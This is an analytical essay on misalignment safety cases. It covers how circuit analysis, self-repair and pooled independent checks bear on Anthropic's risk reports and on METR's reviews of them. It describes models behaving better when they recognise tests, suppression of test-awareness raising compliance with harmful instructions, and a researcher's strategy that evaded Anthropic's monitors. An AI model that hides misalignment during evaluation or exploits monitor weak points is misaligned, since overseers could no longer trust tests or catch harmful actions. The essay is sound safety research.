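Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, wrote that the analysis took six months and information from hundreds of people. The team found that it couldn't rest the case on three large arguments, one each about the model's abilities, its alignment and the controls around it, and ended up with a few dozen smaller claims. A circuit analysis could support one of these claims without being conclusive.

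Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, included "exploratory interpretability investigations" among several kinds of evidence that the model couldn't undermine the tests of its own alignment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low, partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak.

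Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, none of them about circuits. One is that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This claim rests on arguments about experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to create misaligned models, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

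Self-repair could defeat an argument in which a developer finds a circuit, removes it and declares the model safe on that basis, but Anthropic isn't making that argument. Self-repair matters more to these reports where some of the evidence comes from interventions.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

The most important intervention of this kind targets a model's awareness that it is being tested. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the results won't predict its behaviour in use. To reduce this problem with Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal representations related to this awareness, suppressed them, and repeated its behavioural tests.

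Suppression made the model modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from a developer and to help with misuse. It had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic treats the limited effects as some evidence that the model wasn't hiding these kinds of misalignment during tests.

Self-repair makes the limited effects harder to interpret. The model may behave the same way whether or not it represents the situation as a test. Or other parts of the model may still have carried the information that it was a test, just as dormant features helped Gemma keep refusing harmful requests after it lost the active ones. Both cases could produce the same measured behaviour, so a lack of change doesn't show which one occurred.

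The increases are also ambiguous. They could mean that awareness of the test had been restraining the model, or that suppressing any representation of similar strength weakens its refusals. Researchers could check which explanation is right by suppressing unrelated representations by the same amount.

A developer could test for compensation without finding every backup. After suppressing the representations, they could train a probe on later layers to distinguish test prompts from records of real use. If the probe succeeds, and isn't just relying on subject matter or style, the suppression was incomplete. If it fails, and the model's behaviour is still unchanged, the result is much more reassuring.

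Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose misalignment in its own tests. It also didn't use suppression in its most realistic audits, where the model worked with real software tools on isolated computers. To guard against misleading test results, it relies mainly on evidence from monitored use by its own staff, where the model is doing real work and there is no test to recognise. But ordinary work may not include the strange or extreme situations in which a model would misbehave. In the August report, Anthropic still lists as a limitation of its case that the model may be aware of tests more often than it believes.

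### A guarantee or one source of evidence among several

Whether self-repair is a barrier depends partly on what a developer is trying to prove. A developer who wants a circuit analysis to guarantee safety by itself has to rule out every backup and every unfamiliar input, but using it to lower the estimated risk only requires knowing roughly how often the analysis fails and whether other checks would fail on the same models.

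Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a strategy of the less demanding kind, with many "largely-independent lines of defense", including interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly treats mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and discusses how to combine it with behavioural tests. It describes behavioural methods as inadequate against a model that deceives its evaluators, but leaves open whether current interpretability methods are good enough to fill the gap. It also lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as a risk.

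This strategy depends on the checks being independent. If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous models and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous models would pass both. A third such check would reduce this to 0.8%.

Now suppose that half of each check's misses have a common cause. In 10% of dangerous models, the harmful computation doesn't run on any test prompt, so every check misses it. Each check still misses 20% overall, but two together miss about 11%. A third lowers this to just over 10%, and adding more checks of this kind can't bring it below 10%.

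Self-repair mostly causes the less harmful kind of error, one that is not shared across methods. It can mislead an auditor who ablates components, but it doesn't affect an audit that reads activations, a behavioural test of the model to be deployed, or a monitor that watches the model's actions. The error would be shared if a developer relied on several interventions at once. For example, self-repair could distort both a test of whether a dangerous circuit matters and a test that suppresses the model's awareness of being evaluated.

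Untested inputs are a much bigger shared problem, because they affect nearly every check that a developer can run before release. Monitoring during real use, however, covers the inputs that people actually send. With the memory-file model, for example, Anthropic's audit missed the harmful behaviour, but its monitoring detected it. A separate check on training data also flagged the examples that had taught the model to behave that way.

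A METR researcher spent three weeks looking for ways to evade Anthropic's monitors, which caught almost none of the attacks that used the researcher's best strategy. When models attacked with less information about this strategy, the monitors flagged attacks in 14 of 15 groups. Anthropic therefore relies partly on its models not knowing the monitors' weak points, and a more capable model might discover them.

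METR's latest assessment shows how far a pooled case can fall short of a guarantee. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026, a commentary for security specialists). In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent audit of the models.

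If the case for safety rests mostly on models' limited ability, it will weaken as models improve, and developers will need better evidence about what models are inclined to do. Circuit analysis could provide some of it, but only if developers know which failures it shares with their other checks. They could find out by planting faults in a varied set of models, including some with idle backups and some with rare triggers, and running every check on each model. The most useful result would be the share of models whose faults every check misses. Anthropic mostly reports a separate success rate for each check, and that share can't be calculated from those rates.
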